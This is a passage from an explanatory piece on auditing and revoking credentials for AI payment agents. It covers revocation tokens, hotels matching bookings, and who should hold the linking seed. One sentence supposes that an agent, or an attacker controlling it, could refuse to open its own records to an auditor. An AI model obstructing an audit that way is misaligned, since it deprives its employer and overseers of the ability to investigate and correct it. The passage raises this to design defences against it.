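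A hotel that receives the tokens also learns that somebody is investigating one of the employer's agents, and it can tell which of its own bookings came from that agent. As with a recall notice, two hotels could compare their matches.

#### What the procedure needs

The services must have kept the presentations they received. The Chinese system requires services that demand accountability to do this, but zkRevoke doesn't. Presentations need little storage, so the employer could reasonably make keeping them a condition of payment. The auditor must also know which services to ask. The payment company could list every hotel that any of the employer's 1,000 agents paid on the three days, without revealing which agent paid which hotel. For actions that involve no payment, the auditor might have to publish the tokens and hope that services respond.

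The keeper of the seed must be neither the agent nor the employer. The agent, or an attacker controlling it, could refuse to open its own records. An employer with the seed could link an agent's presentations, and so open its records, without asking anybody. The provider's wallet needs a copy of the seed to make presentations, but the provider is a poor keeper because the auditor may be checking the provider's own log.

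In the published design, the employer generates the seed. For a separate keeper to hold the seed without the employer ever seeing it, the keeper would have to generate it and give the employer a single hash of the seed, the permissions and the expiry date to sign. The keeper would also have to prove that the hash was computed from the agreed permissions, because otherwise the employer might unknowingly sign a much higher spending limit.

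The keeper would also have to publish the revocation tokens every epoch, or 1,440 times a day if epochs last one minute. If its computers failed, services that require a current list would refuse all 1,000 agents until it published one. If it ignored a request to revoke an agent, the agent could keep spending. The employer would want a contract with penalties for delay and a second way to stop the agents, such as a shared heartbeat.

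A dishonest keeper could also sell tokens or open records for no good reason. Splitting the seed among several organisations would make this harder, but they would then have to calculate tokens jointly without reassembling the seed, which would be slow to do every minute. As a simpler safeguard, the keeper could log every opening and tell the employee once the investigation was over. The employee could then challenge an opening that had no proper cause. People traced through the Chinese system can't do this if nobody tells them they were traced.
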